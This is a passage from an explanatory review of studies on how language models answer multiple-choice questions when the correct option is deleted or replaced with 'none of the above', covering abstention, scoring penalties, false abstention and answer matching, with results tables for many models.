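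Tests without answer options better support the case for caution about using language models in the clinic. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing questions correctly but scored 79.3% on realistic healthcare conversations. GPT did best on the conversations, with 88.0%. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models that were getting better at diagnosis when given comprehensive patient information, but still did poorly at differential diagnosis (listing the possible conditions) when information was lacking.

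## Experiments on questions the model has already answered correctly

A model that picks a wrong option after researchers remove the right one may never have known the answer. The models that Bedi and colleagues tested had done well on the original medical questions, but total scores don't show which questions a model got right at first and wrong after the change. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 original questions right and 40 of the altered ones. It missed only 30 of the originals but 60 of the altered versions, so at least 30 of those 60 are questions it had first answered correctly. It may or may not have answered the other 30 correctly before. Researchers can measure how often a model fails on questions it had answered correctly by altering only those questions.

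A single correct answer may still be a lucky guess. The partial eliminator in the worked example answers 60 questions correctly without guessing and another 20 by guessing. If it never guesses NOTA, it fails on those 20 when NOTA replaces the key. Its failure rate on the questions it had answered correctly is then a quarter, even though it makes no mistakes on the 60 it doesn't guess on. Requiring a correct answer in each of three runs would reduce this rate. If its guesses were independent, it would guess correctly all three times on only about 5 of the 40 questions it guesses on, and its failure rate on the 65 questions that met the requirement would be 8%.

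### The "least incorrect option"

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* used a strict filter of this kind. The researchers sampled questions from MMLU and MedMCQA that test knowledge rather than calculation. For each of seven models, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. This excludes questions a model got right only because it favours the letter A.

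Each model's set contained only questions it had already answered correctly, so every model started with a perfect score. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "None of the above" (NOTA). In a separate test, they asked the model about each original option on its own, as a true-or-false question. The table gives the results for MMLU, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Accepts the correct option as true | Rejects a wrong option as false | Picks NOTA when it is correct |
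| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 73% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 69% | 24% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 91% | 59% | 25% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 42% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B | 70% | 53% | 17% |

These models are from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are outdated, but the pattern led to an influential hypothesis. The researchers suggest that a model may rate its chosen option as the most accurate on the list without rejecting the others as false. They think training may be responsible, because it teaches models to rank possible continuations and pick the best one, without teaching them to treat that one as the only correct one.

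In the true-or-false test, Llama-3-70B accepted 58% of the wrong options when they were presented one at a time, with no NOTA option to avoid and no better option to compare them with. If its errors were independent, it would reject all three distractors on only 7% of the questions, and it picked NOTA more often than that in the NOTA test. Its low NOTA score in this experiment can therefore be explained without a bias against NOTA.

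The model could still partly distinguish right options from wrong ones. It accepted 97% of the right options and 58% of the wrong ones, which by the signal detection formulas gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a strong bias towards "true". GPT-4o had a d′ of about 2.3 and a weaker bias. Much of the problem was that the models accepted too many wrong options because of this bias.

The researchers also measured the probability that four of the models gave to "yes". For the wrong option that a model favoured most, they averaged this probability over only the cases where the model had mistakenly said yes. The average was 84–99% of the figure for correct options. The models were therefore about as confident in these mistakes as in their correct answers, but this does not show that they could barely tell wrong options from correct ones in general.

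In another test, meaningless text replaced the correct option, and the prompt said that the model could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so about 60% of the time. It scored 60% with NOTA when given no examples and 69% when given some, so the phrase "none of the above" probably isn't what kept it from choosing that option. GPT-4o mini replied "no answer" only 33% of the time.

The last two tests used questions that the models had got wrong. In the first, the models were asked to select every correct option, and they included the correct answer 79–94% of the time. This is weak evidence that they recognised it, because a model that selected everything would score 100%. The second test is more informative. It replaced the wrong option that a model had chosen with meaningless text. The models then switched to the correct answer on 31–58% of the questions, compared with 33% for a random pick among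 the three remaining options. Several models had evidently ranked the correct answer second more often than chance would predict.

Newer models also give probabilities that depend on the rest of the list. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* examined three models that return a probability for each option. In lists with several correct options, the correct option that the model ranked second got an average probability of 11–19%. When the researchers deleted the correct option ranked first, that rose to 53–71%. The second option was correct in both lists, so its low probability in the first showed only that the model ranked another option higher. The same effect may explain why the video models stayed confident after researchers removed the correct option.

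*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) examined the internals of models and found that they select a winning option before the prompt asks for an answer and attach its letter later. This is consistent with models choosing the best match, but also with models requiring the winner to meet some standard.

### Deleting the answer to a solved mathematics problem

Jinhyeok Kim and Hye-Young Jung ran a similar test on much newer models in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They took 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, after filtering out those with faulty or ambiguous options, and deleted the correct option from each. Models could choose one of the nine remaining options or reply ABSTAIN. They instructed the models to reason step by step and to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The prompt also included a scoring rule of 4 points for a correct answer, minus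 1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

Each model answered the original questions three times, and its stable-correct subset contains the questions it got right every time. The last two columns show how often it chose a wrong option after the deletion.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Chose a wrong option, all questions | Chose a wrong option, stable-correct subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
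| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Restricting the test to questions a model has already answered correctly barely lowers the rates of wrong choices. About 85% of GPT-5's wrong choices were on questions it had answered correctly all three times. GPT-5 did do better on these questions, since the figures imply that it chose a wrong option on about half of the other 38. But 38 questions are too few for not knowing the answer to explain more than a small part of its failures.

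Lucky guesses can't explain much of GPT-5's 10% either. Its original accuracy was 98.3%, so even if half its guesses were right, it could have guessed on only about 3% of the questions, and it would have guessed right in all three runs on few of those. The filter is weaker for the GPT-4.1 models because Kim and Jung ran them at a temperature of zero, which makes a model more likely to repeat a lucky answer.

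The open model Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate, 8.6%, but only about 77% of its replies after the deletion were complete and readable. The rate excludes the rest, which may have come from harder questions.

Two of GPT-5 mini's answers show how a model can solve a problem and still choose the wrong option. One problem asked for the sum of an infinite series. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated 1.58198 both with and without the key, 1.581, among the options. It chose 1.581 when it was listed, but when it wasn't, the model wrote that the closest option was 1.618 and chose that. The other problem is equivalent to asking how many people a group needs before it must contain either three who all know each other or two who don't. GPT-5 mini worked out the answer, 3, and noticed that it was missing. It then recalled that the answer is 6 if the second condition also requires three people, decided that this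 must be the intended question, and chose 6.

Choosing 1.618 is a clear case of best-match choice. Choosing 6 is closer to what a student might do on an exam with a misprint, although the instructions had told the model to abstain. Older models did similar things. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* reports that in 29% of the multiple-choice outputs from a Gemma model and 14% from a Llama model, the model kept recalculating to reach a listed number when it should have chosen an option such as "Something else".

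The rates were much higher outside mathematics. Kim and Jung also tested two models on 340 MMLU questions from mixed subjects, filtered from a set that Góral and colleagues had used earlier. On the questions it had reliably solved, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 42.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. Qwen3-8B did so 32.7% of the time, compared with 8.6%. The mixed questions had only three options left after the deletion, so the subject isn't the only difference. Still, the gap is consistent with the results for o3-mini, whose accuracy fell little in mathematics but very sharply in literature.

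### When a wrong guess is worth the risk

Abstaining was always the best response in this experiment, but the models had no way of knowing that. They could only estimate the chance that some option was right. If that chance is p, the expected score from choosing the option is

4p − 1 × (1 − p) = 5p − 1

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero, when the probability p of a correct answer is greater than 1/5. In general, with a reward R for a correct answer and a penalty L for a wrong one, this threshold is L / (R + L). Kim and Jung also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2, which put the threshold at 1/9 and 1/3.

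A break-even point of 1/5 is low enough that a blind guess on an ordinary four-option question earns 0.25 points on average. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scores as an example of a low-risk setting, in which a model should generally answer.

After the deletion, a model's decision also depends on q, its estimate of the probability that the list contains the right answer. A blind guess among nine options has a q/9 chance of being right, which is always below the 1/5 needed to justify guessing, so a model with no idea of the answer should abstain. On the mixed-subject questions, which had only three options, the chance is q/3, so an unsure model could rationally have guessed if q was above 60%.

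Even so, a model that has just calculated 1.58198 should give 1.618 almost no chance of being right, so it should abstain under all three penalties instead of choosing 1.618.

Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 changed no model's rate on its stable-correct subset by more than 1.5 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's rate went from 13.1% to 13.2%. This alone is weak evidence that models ignore penalties, because a rational model would change its response only when its confidence was between 1/9 and 1/3, and its confidence may rarely be in that range on mathematics problems it can solve.

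Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested a far wider range of penalties. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and varied the penalty for a wrong one from 0.1 to 100, which moves the break-even confidence for answering from 9% to 99%. The models abstained at nearly the same rate throughout, even on very hard questions that they often got wrong. The researchers then used the models' stated confidence to calculate whether each question should be answered, and replaced the models' decisions with the results. Under high penalties, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09, which is still below the zero it would have scored by abstaining on every question.

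Models may be able to work out when refusing is best but fail to do so while also answering a question. Wu and colleagues tried a rule under which a wrong answer lost a point and a right one earned nothing, so refusing was always best. Models refused only 6–42% of a set of hard science questions. When offered a gamble with the same odds and no question to answer, they refused 93–99% of the time. Splitting the task into separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision improved scores when wrong answers were heavily penalized.

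*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the more direct remedy of stating the break-even confidence level in the prompt. For example, if an error loses 9 points, the prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the stated threshold had little effect on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models may respond better. Moon notes that four leading models in an earlier test did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

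Wording mattered much more than the penalty in Kim and Jung's experiment too. They compared three instructions while keeping the scores at +4, −1 and 0. The figures show how often each model made a wrong choice on its stable-correct subset.

| Model | Maximise your expected score | Abstain if you are unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
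| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

The instruction in the last column tells the model that the list may be faulty, which should lower q in the calculation. Telling a model to abstain if it is unsure doesn't do this, and a model that has solved the problem has no reason to be unsure of its answer. The two instructions differ in the same way as "none of the above" and "I don't know". Still, a model that had calculated the answer and compared it with the list wouldn't have needed to be told that the list might be faulty.

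### Asking directly for the wrong answer

Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, tested process of elimination without a NOTA option. They reduced science and common-sense questions to two options and asked models for the correct option in one task and the incorrect option in the other. Both tasks require the same knowledge, since identifying one option also identifies the other.

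All seven models did worse on all four sets of questions when they had to name the incorrect option instead of the correct one. On the ARC science questions, GPT-3.5 scored 95% when it reasoned about which option was correct and 86% when it reasoned about which was incorrect. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 97% of the time when asked for the correct option again, while its responses to the two tasks implied the same answer only 86% of the time.

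The reversed task tests whether a model follows instructions as well as whether it can eliminate wrong options. Without written reasoning, Llama-2-13B scored 82% on the direct task and 27% on the reversed one, where guessing would score 50%. It must often have given the correct option when asked for the incorrect one, so it had the knowledge but didn't follow the instruction. The researchers include an explanation with the same error. On a question about what to call someone who isn't clever, the model explained that "stupid" fits the description, then gave "stupid" as the incorrect answer.

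Balepur and colleagues suggest that training text contains many explanations of why an answer is right and few of why one is wrong. They also had Llama-2 models eliminate options one at a time from full questions before choosing an answer, and accuracy fell with every round. Newer models have less trouble identifying wrong options. In the medical tests by Cocchieri and colleagues, GPT-5 mini was much better at naming the wrong options than at choosing NOTA, so trouble with the word "incorrect" is unlikely to explain much of what newer models get wrong.

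The researchers left out mathematics because eliminating wrong answers there often isn't a separate skill from finding the right one. To show that 2 + 2 × 2 isn't 4, a solver more or less has to work out that it is 6. For the same reason, a model that has solved one of Kim and Jung's problems already has what it needs to reject the other nine options.

### Changing the question instead of the options

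Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten models rewrite multiple-choice questions so that NOTA became correct. They, too, counted a question only if the model had answered the original correctly. They also dropped about a quarter of the NOTA cases because the model judged that the option wouldn't make sense, for instance when the existing options covered every possibility.

In their design, unlike in the other experiments, the model changes the question and keeps the options. In the prompt's example, "What is 3 + 5?" becomes "What is 3 + 15?", the options 8, 9, 10 and 11 stay, and NOTA is added as a fifth. The original answer, 8, is now a distractor, so a model that remembers the original question has a familiar wrong answer to choose. Earlier success is also weaker evidence of ability here than in the other experiments, because a model that could solve the original question may be unable to solve the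 new one it wrote.

A companion test helps separate these problems. The model again rewrote the question, this time to make a different listed option correct. GPT-5.2 had a chance-corrected score of 0.47 on that test and 0.13 with NOTA, which suggests that rejecting all the listed options added to its difficulties. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.26 on the companion test and 0.71 with NOTA. It may have been better at making every option wrong than at making one particular option right. The standard errors are about 0.16, so GPT-5.2's gap could be due to chance. Faulty rewriting could also still explain some of the failures.

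### What an earlier correct answer proves

The filters in these studies remove unstable guesses but not best-match choices. The best-match chooser in the worked example would choose the same options however they were ordered and on every run, so all 80 of its correct answers would pass either filter. It would still fail all 80 questions once the correct option was removed. A researcher could conclude that it knew the 80 answers and ignored what it knew, when it may not have been able to produce any of them without seeing the options.

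A model may fail on a question it has already answered correctly because it knows the answer but doesn't use it to reject the listed options, or because it could only find the answer earlier when it was among the options. The first explanation applies to the two examples Kim and Jung print, in which GPT-5 mini wrote down the right value before choosing a wrong one, but they don't count how often this happened. The second is harder to rule out for the knowledge questions in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, which have no written working to check.

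Each model also has its own set of solved questions. GPT-5 solved 1,080 of the 1,118 mathematics problems and GPT-4.1 nano only 726, presumably the easier ones, so the difference between their rates probably understates the difference between the models. None of these studies used the stricter filter of keeping only the questions that a model can answer without seeing any options.

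## Experiments that offer abstention

A model may pick an option from a list with no right answer because it failed to detect that the answer was missing. It may also have lacked the knowledge to answer and failed to detect that gap, or it may have detected the problem but followed the prompt's instruction to pick an option. Experiments that let a model decline can help separate these failures, but only if they vary the instructions and also include questions with a right answer among the options.

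### Easy sums with two wrong answers

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) asked models to add two numbers, a task easy enough that ignorance is unlikely to explain a failure. One question asks for 59 + 63 and offers only 117 and 123, with no NOTA option. The prompt includes the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". One condition adds a statement that the answer may not be among the options, another adds nothing, and a third adds an instruction to choose exactly one. A model succeeds if it points out that no option is right or gives the correct sum, 122.

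| Model | Accuracy with the right sum listed | Success when told it may be missing | Success with no hint | Success when told to choose one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 65% | 57% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 39% | 42% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 95% | 100% | 43% | 92% |

Addition can't have been the obstacle, even for these 2024 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0% to 99% when the prompt included a hint that the answer might be missing, so the model could probably detect missing answers. However, the researchers didn't test the same hint on sums whose answer was listed, so they can't rule out that it made the model reject every list. GPT-4o's scores are harder to interpret because the prompt still required a letter, and a model that follows this instruction literally can't report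 a missing answer even if it detects one.

It is also debatable whether picking 123 is a failure when the user has said to choose exactly one option. Góral and colleagues think a good model should override such an instruction, an ability they call "reflective judgment".

Two of their other tests suggest that many of the failures came from following instructions. When they replaced the numbers with unrelated nouns such as "elephant", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked an option every time, although the models are unlikely to have mistaken a noun for a sum. In another test, deleting the line "Respond solely with A or B" raised the success rate without a hint from 9% to 84%. The line's exact wording also mattered. Llama 3.1-405B succeeded 43% of the time with the original line and 80% on average across six versions of it.

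*When No Answer Is Correct* also found that permission to decline made a large difference. The researchers deleted the correct answers to questions about videos. When the prompt only asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose, it indicated that no option was correct just 2% of the time. It picked a printed NOTA option 34% of the time, and replied "none" 44% of the time when the prompt allowed that. Even with permission, it failed to reject the wrong options more than half the time. The form of permission mattered much more for other models. Qwen2.5-Omni chose the printed option 20% of the time and replied "none" 62% of the time, while the figures for MiMo-VL were 41% and 9%.

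### Does training for helpfulness encourage a forced choice?

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually then train it on examples of instructions and good replies, and after that on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Góral and colleagues suggest that this later training makes models prioritize following the user's instructions over questioning them, so that a model gives one of the two letters even when it could tell that both answers are wrong.

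They tested several models before and after such training. The table shows success rates on the sums without a hint.

| Model | Base | After further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% after instruction training, then 100% after a further stage |

The Qwen models fit the hypothesis. DeepSeekMath fits only partly, because its later training stage, which the researchers classify as training on human feedback, more than reversed the loss. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B also did better than its base version on MMLU questions.

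The base models' high scores may not show good judgement. A base model hasn't been specially trained to follow instructions such as "Respond solely with A or B", so it may write 122 without using the options, which counts as a success. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as a refusal to answer, so writing 122 wouldn't qualify. In one printed example, the base version of Qwen2-Math did detect that 122 wasn't listed, but then made up and answered more arithmetic questions. Further training may therefore have made these models follow instructions more closely without making them worse at detecting a missing answer. That would still support the claim that training encourages a forced choice, but not the stronger claim that it damages a model's reasoning.

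*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines the training stages in more detail. Its 20 sets of questions include many that are unanswerable because of a false premise, missing information or some other fault. The study tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage. Training on example replies and then on human preferences made the model better at abstaining on most kinds of question. The main exception was questions with missing information, where abstention fell sharply after the training on example replies. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, also reduced abstention. These results are evidence against the idea that preference training generally reduces abstention. The evidence is indirect, because the benchmark's altered MMLU questions leave out information needed to solve them rather than the correct option.

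Góral and colleagues also suspect the training data. They checked 50 mathematical conversations from a public collection of human preferences and found that more than 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. In one, the rater preferred 3.16 to 3 as the square root of 9. But they didn't train a model on corrected data, and it isn't obvious why errors like this would make a model reluctant to reject all the options. They note that Meta let its raters write their own answer when they disliked the ones offered, which might explain why Llama 3.1-405B did well. However, Llama 3.1-8B, from the same series, scored zero in all three conditions.

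People, like models, sometimes choose an option when none is correct. Góral and colleagues gave 50 people a quiz of 30 sums, three of which had no correct option. Participants typed their answers, so they could write "14" or "none" instead of A or B. They averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary sums, but 14 of the 50 participants missed all three faulty ones.

The other figures from the quiz are unreliable. The researchers report that people caught 2.02 of the three faulty sums on average, but also that 14 people caught none and 15 missed exactly one. Even if the other 21 had caught all three, the average would be only 1.86. Their claim that over 80% of people struggled with the faulty sums seems to count everyone except the eight who got the whole quiz right. Still, some people who could add seem to have chosen a wrong sum when told to choose, so this behaviour doesn't require the kind of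 training that language models get.

### Abstaining when there is an answer

Suppose a test has 100 questions with a correct answer on the list and 100 without. A perfect model declines only the 100 that lack one. A model that tosses a coin declines 50 of each. Both have an overall abstention rate of 50%. Their abstention rates on the questions without a correct answer differ, at 100% and 50%, but a model that declines everything would also score 100%. The false-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions that a model declines, is 0% for the perfect model, 50% for the coin-tosser and 100% for the model that always declines.

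False abstentions matter even more when few questions lack a correct option. If 50 of 1,000 questions have no correct option, a model that abstains on 80% of those and 10% of the rest will abstain correctly on 40 questions and incorrectly on 95, so most of its abstentions will be mistakes.

In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested models on 2,900 questions from MMLU, Pop-QA (facts about named people and works) and a new set about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. In half of the questions, they replaced the correct answer with a plausible but wrong one. Every question included the option "I Don't Know/None of the Above". Some prompts warned of the consequences of wrong answers, and some asked the model to reason step by step.

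They report the overall abstention rate and the rate on unanswerable questions. Half the questions are answerable and half are not, so the false-abstention rate (the rate on answerable questions) is twice the overall rate minus the rate on unanswerable questions. The last column of the table, which covers the MMLU questions, comes from this calculation.

| Model and prompt | Correct on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions |
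| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no warning | 77% | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, warning | 75% | 39% | 3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, warning and step by step | 79% | 59% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no warning | 62% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, warning and step by step | 43% | 65% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B, no warning | 47% | 19% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B, warning | 27% | 71% | 57% |

The warning made Mistral 7B more likely to decline questions but no better at telling unanswerable ones from answerable ones. It declined 71% of the unanswerable questions, up from 19%, but also 57% of the answerable ones, up from 9%, and its d′ was about 0.4 both times. GPT-4 Turbo did improve, from a d′ of 1.3 to about 1.6. With the warning and written steps, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined two in five of the questions it should have answered, even though its overall abstention rate of 54% was close to the ideal 50%.

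Like a bare ABSTAIN, the combined option doesn't show whether a model rejected every listed answer or couldn't identify the correct one. Without the warning, Mistral chose a wrong answer to about 44% of the answerable questions, so some of its refusals with the warning may have been on questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its refusals were somewhat selective, since its accuracy on the answerable questions it did answer rose from 51% to 62% with the warning. But the share of all answerable questions it got right fell by 20 percentage points. MetaMedQA avoids this ambiguity by using separate categories for missing and unknown answers.

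Madhusudhan and colleagues also tried to measure whether models recognize what they don't know by asking them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and counting any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. This didn't consistently improve the results, so the ratings were not a very good guide to what the models knew.

How often GPT-4 Turbo abstained depended heavily on the questions. When given no warning, it declined 84% of the unanswerable questions on Pop-QA and only 8% of the answerable ones. The abstention option had the same wording as on MMLU, so a fixed aversion to it can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo chose it so rarely on MMLU. Newer models decline much more often in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, but the paper's main results don't include a false-abstention rate.

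### Why "I don't know" loses marks

Most benchmarks give one mark for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a researcher adds "I don't know" to an ordinary four-option question, choosing it earns nothing, while a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average. In the earlier formula for when to answer, L / (R + L), the penalty L is zero, so the threshold is also zero, and a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing rather than abstaining.

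Two models might know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. If one guesses blindly at the rest, it scores 70 on average, while the other chooses "I don't know" and scores 60. The second is more useful to anyone who wants to know which answers to trust, but it would rank lower on a leaderboard. Training also usually rewards producing an answer, as *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) points out.

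A model that rarely chooses "I don't know" under this scoring may be overconfident, or it may detect that it lacks the answer and guess anyway because a guess can earn marks. The score can't distinguish between the two. If a model does choose the option, something other than the score must account for it, such as an instruction or training that favours admitting ignorance.

The scoring works differently in the test by Madhusudhan and colleagues, because "I Don't Know/None of the Above" is the correct answer to half of the questions. A model with no idea would get half of them right by always choosing it, and only an eighth by guessing among the other four options. More generally, if q is the chance that the answer is missing and there are n other options, a model with no idea does better by declining when

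q > (1 − q) / n, or q > 1 / (n + 1)

With four other options, q must therefore be above 20%. The standard prompt didn't say how often the answer would be missing, so a model that expected an ordinary exam might reasonably have put the chance lower and guessed.

In the experiments that varied the penalty for wrong answers, models mostly didn't take it into account. Deducting marks would give them a reason to choose "I don't know" on ordinary questions too, but it only helps if they respond to the penalty.

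### Missing answers in questions about images

In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a main score that penalises false abstention. They took 820 questions about images and made a second version of each with the correct option removed. Under this score, called dual accuracy, a model gets credit only if it answers the original correctly and recognises that the second version has no answer. A model that always declines scores zero, as does one that always picks the best match. Each model also has to succeed with the options in several different orders, which makes lucky guesses rare.

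They removed questions that GPT-4 could answer without the image. For the rest, they checked whether any option left after deleting the correct answer might also be right. For example, if the deleted answer to a question about the people in a picture was "friends", "colleagues" might still be defensible.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Dual accuracy, no hint | Dual accuracy, NOTA option | Dual accuracy, NOTA option and instruction |
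| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 46% | 58% | 59% |
| InternVL2-40B | 91% | 44% | 56% | 68% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86% | 5% | 29% | 26% |
| CogVLM-17B | 72% | 1% | 39% | 4% |

LLaVA-OneVision-7B was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o on the original questions but had much lower dual accuracy. When prompted to choose NOTA if every option was wrong, CogVLM-17B chose it even for most of the questions that did have an answer. Dual accuracy is useful here because this behavior would have looked like an improvement on the missing-answer questions alone.

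Dual accuracy doesn't separate ignorance from failure to notice, since a model that never knew the answer also fails the pair. But the original accuracies are high enough that ignorance can't explain most of the failures.

Miyai and colleagues also tested questions whose options were all irrelevant, and these were easier to reject. With a NOTA option, GPT-4o's dual accuracy was 69% on these questions, compared with 58% when only the correct answer was missing. A training experiment in an earlier version of the study suggests that learning to reject irrelevant options doesn't teach a model to check plausible ones. After training on lists of irrelevant options, LLaVA-NeXT-34B rejected 96% of new lists of that kind but only 47% of lists missing just the correct answer. After training on lists missing the correct answer, it rejected 96% of the irrelevant lists and 74% of those missing the answer.

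Hasanov and colleagues found a similar difference in November 2026 when they tried to control abstention by changing a model's internal activity. They identified features that were active when LLaVA-1.6, an older 7-billion-parameter model, correctly chose "Unanswerable", and strengthened those features while the model read new questions. This helped most when the image or the options didn't match the question. When only the correct answer was missing, simpler methods that reject low-confidence answers were still competitive. The model may have no single internal signal for every kind of unanswerable question, but one method's poor results on one small model are weak evidence of that.

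### Reasoning models and missing information

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions, but they correctly abstained 24% less often on average. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

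This seems to conflict with the MMLU experiment by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, in which the same version of DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest relative drop when NOTA replaced the correct answer. Written reasoning also helped GPT-4 Turbo decline more of the unanswerable questions in the test by Madhusudhan and colleagues.

The difference is probably due to what was missing. If only the correct option is gone, a model can work out the answer and see that it isn't listed, so more reasoning should help. If the question itself lacks information, there is no answer to work out. One of Kirichenko and colleagues' examples asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A model that keeps trying to calculate a dose can make up a weight, and the researchers found that reasoning models often invented missing details like this.

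The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. Some of their failures may therefore be like Claude 3 Haiku's when it was asked to add 59 and 63 step by step. It correctly calculated 122, then answered "B. 123".

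## Comparisons with free answers and larger pools of options

When NOTA replaces the correct option, a model can no longer find the answer on the list and must also reject every other option, so a drop in its score reflects both changes. Researchers have measured more directly how much the list helps by showing the options without the question, by hiding the options and grading the model's own answer, and by adding wrong options while keeping the right one.

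### Answering without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open models only the four options of each question, after some solved examples in the same format. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models clearly beat a program that always picks the most common letter. The biggest margin was 33 points, for Llama-2-70B on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a text. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so models may be able to identify the correct answer by style alone.

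In a test for memorisation, models saw the question with four blank options or with the correct answer printed four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. They probably hadn't memorised the letters, but a model could still remember the wording of an answer, as GPT-5-mini may have done when it picked "Reassurance" in the question about the newborn's foot.

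Models sometimes inferred the missing question. The researchers prompted Llama-2-70B to write the question and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which it wrote an answerable question and picked the correct option, and in 42% of them its question had the same meaning as the original.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test on 12 newer models. GPT-5 answered 56% of the ARC science questions correctly from the options alone. Reasoning before answering improved these scores in only 15 of 36 cases. The written reasoning suggests that the models often recalled facts, guessed the question or rejected false statements (one model wrote that spiders eat insects, not grass).

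The models also used shallow cues in the options. One question asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", it chose the glass bottle.

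Knowing that spiders don't eat grass still helps a model after NOTA replaces the key, but looking for the odd one out doesn't, because the odd one was the key. A model may not need either strategy when it can see the question, though, so we can't infer from its score without the question how it got its ordinary score.

### Grading free answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets about 10%. MMLU-Pro's longer lists of options lowered the score from guessing but seem to have added cues to the correct answer, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra distractors. The same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without the training, so an ordinary model doesn't use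 all of these cues.

Their alternative is answer matching, in which a model answers the question without seeing any options and a second model checks whether its answer means the same as the reference answer. They tested this on hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark, where a program can check free answers exactly. The table shows how closely each method of scoring Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program on individual questions, measured by Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

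| Way of scoring | Agreement with exact checking |
| --- | --- |
| A second model compares the free answer with the recorded one | 0.97 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

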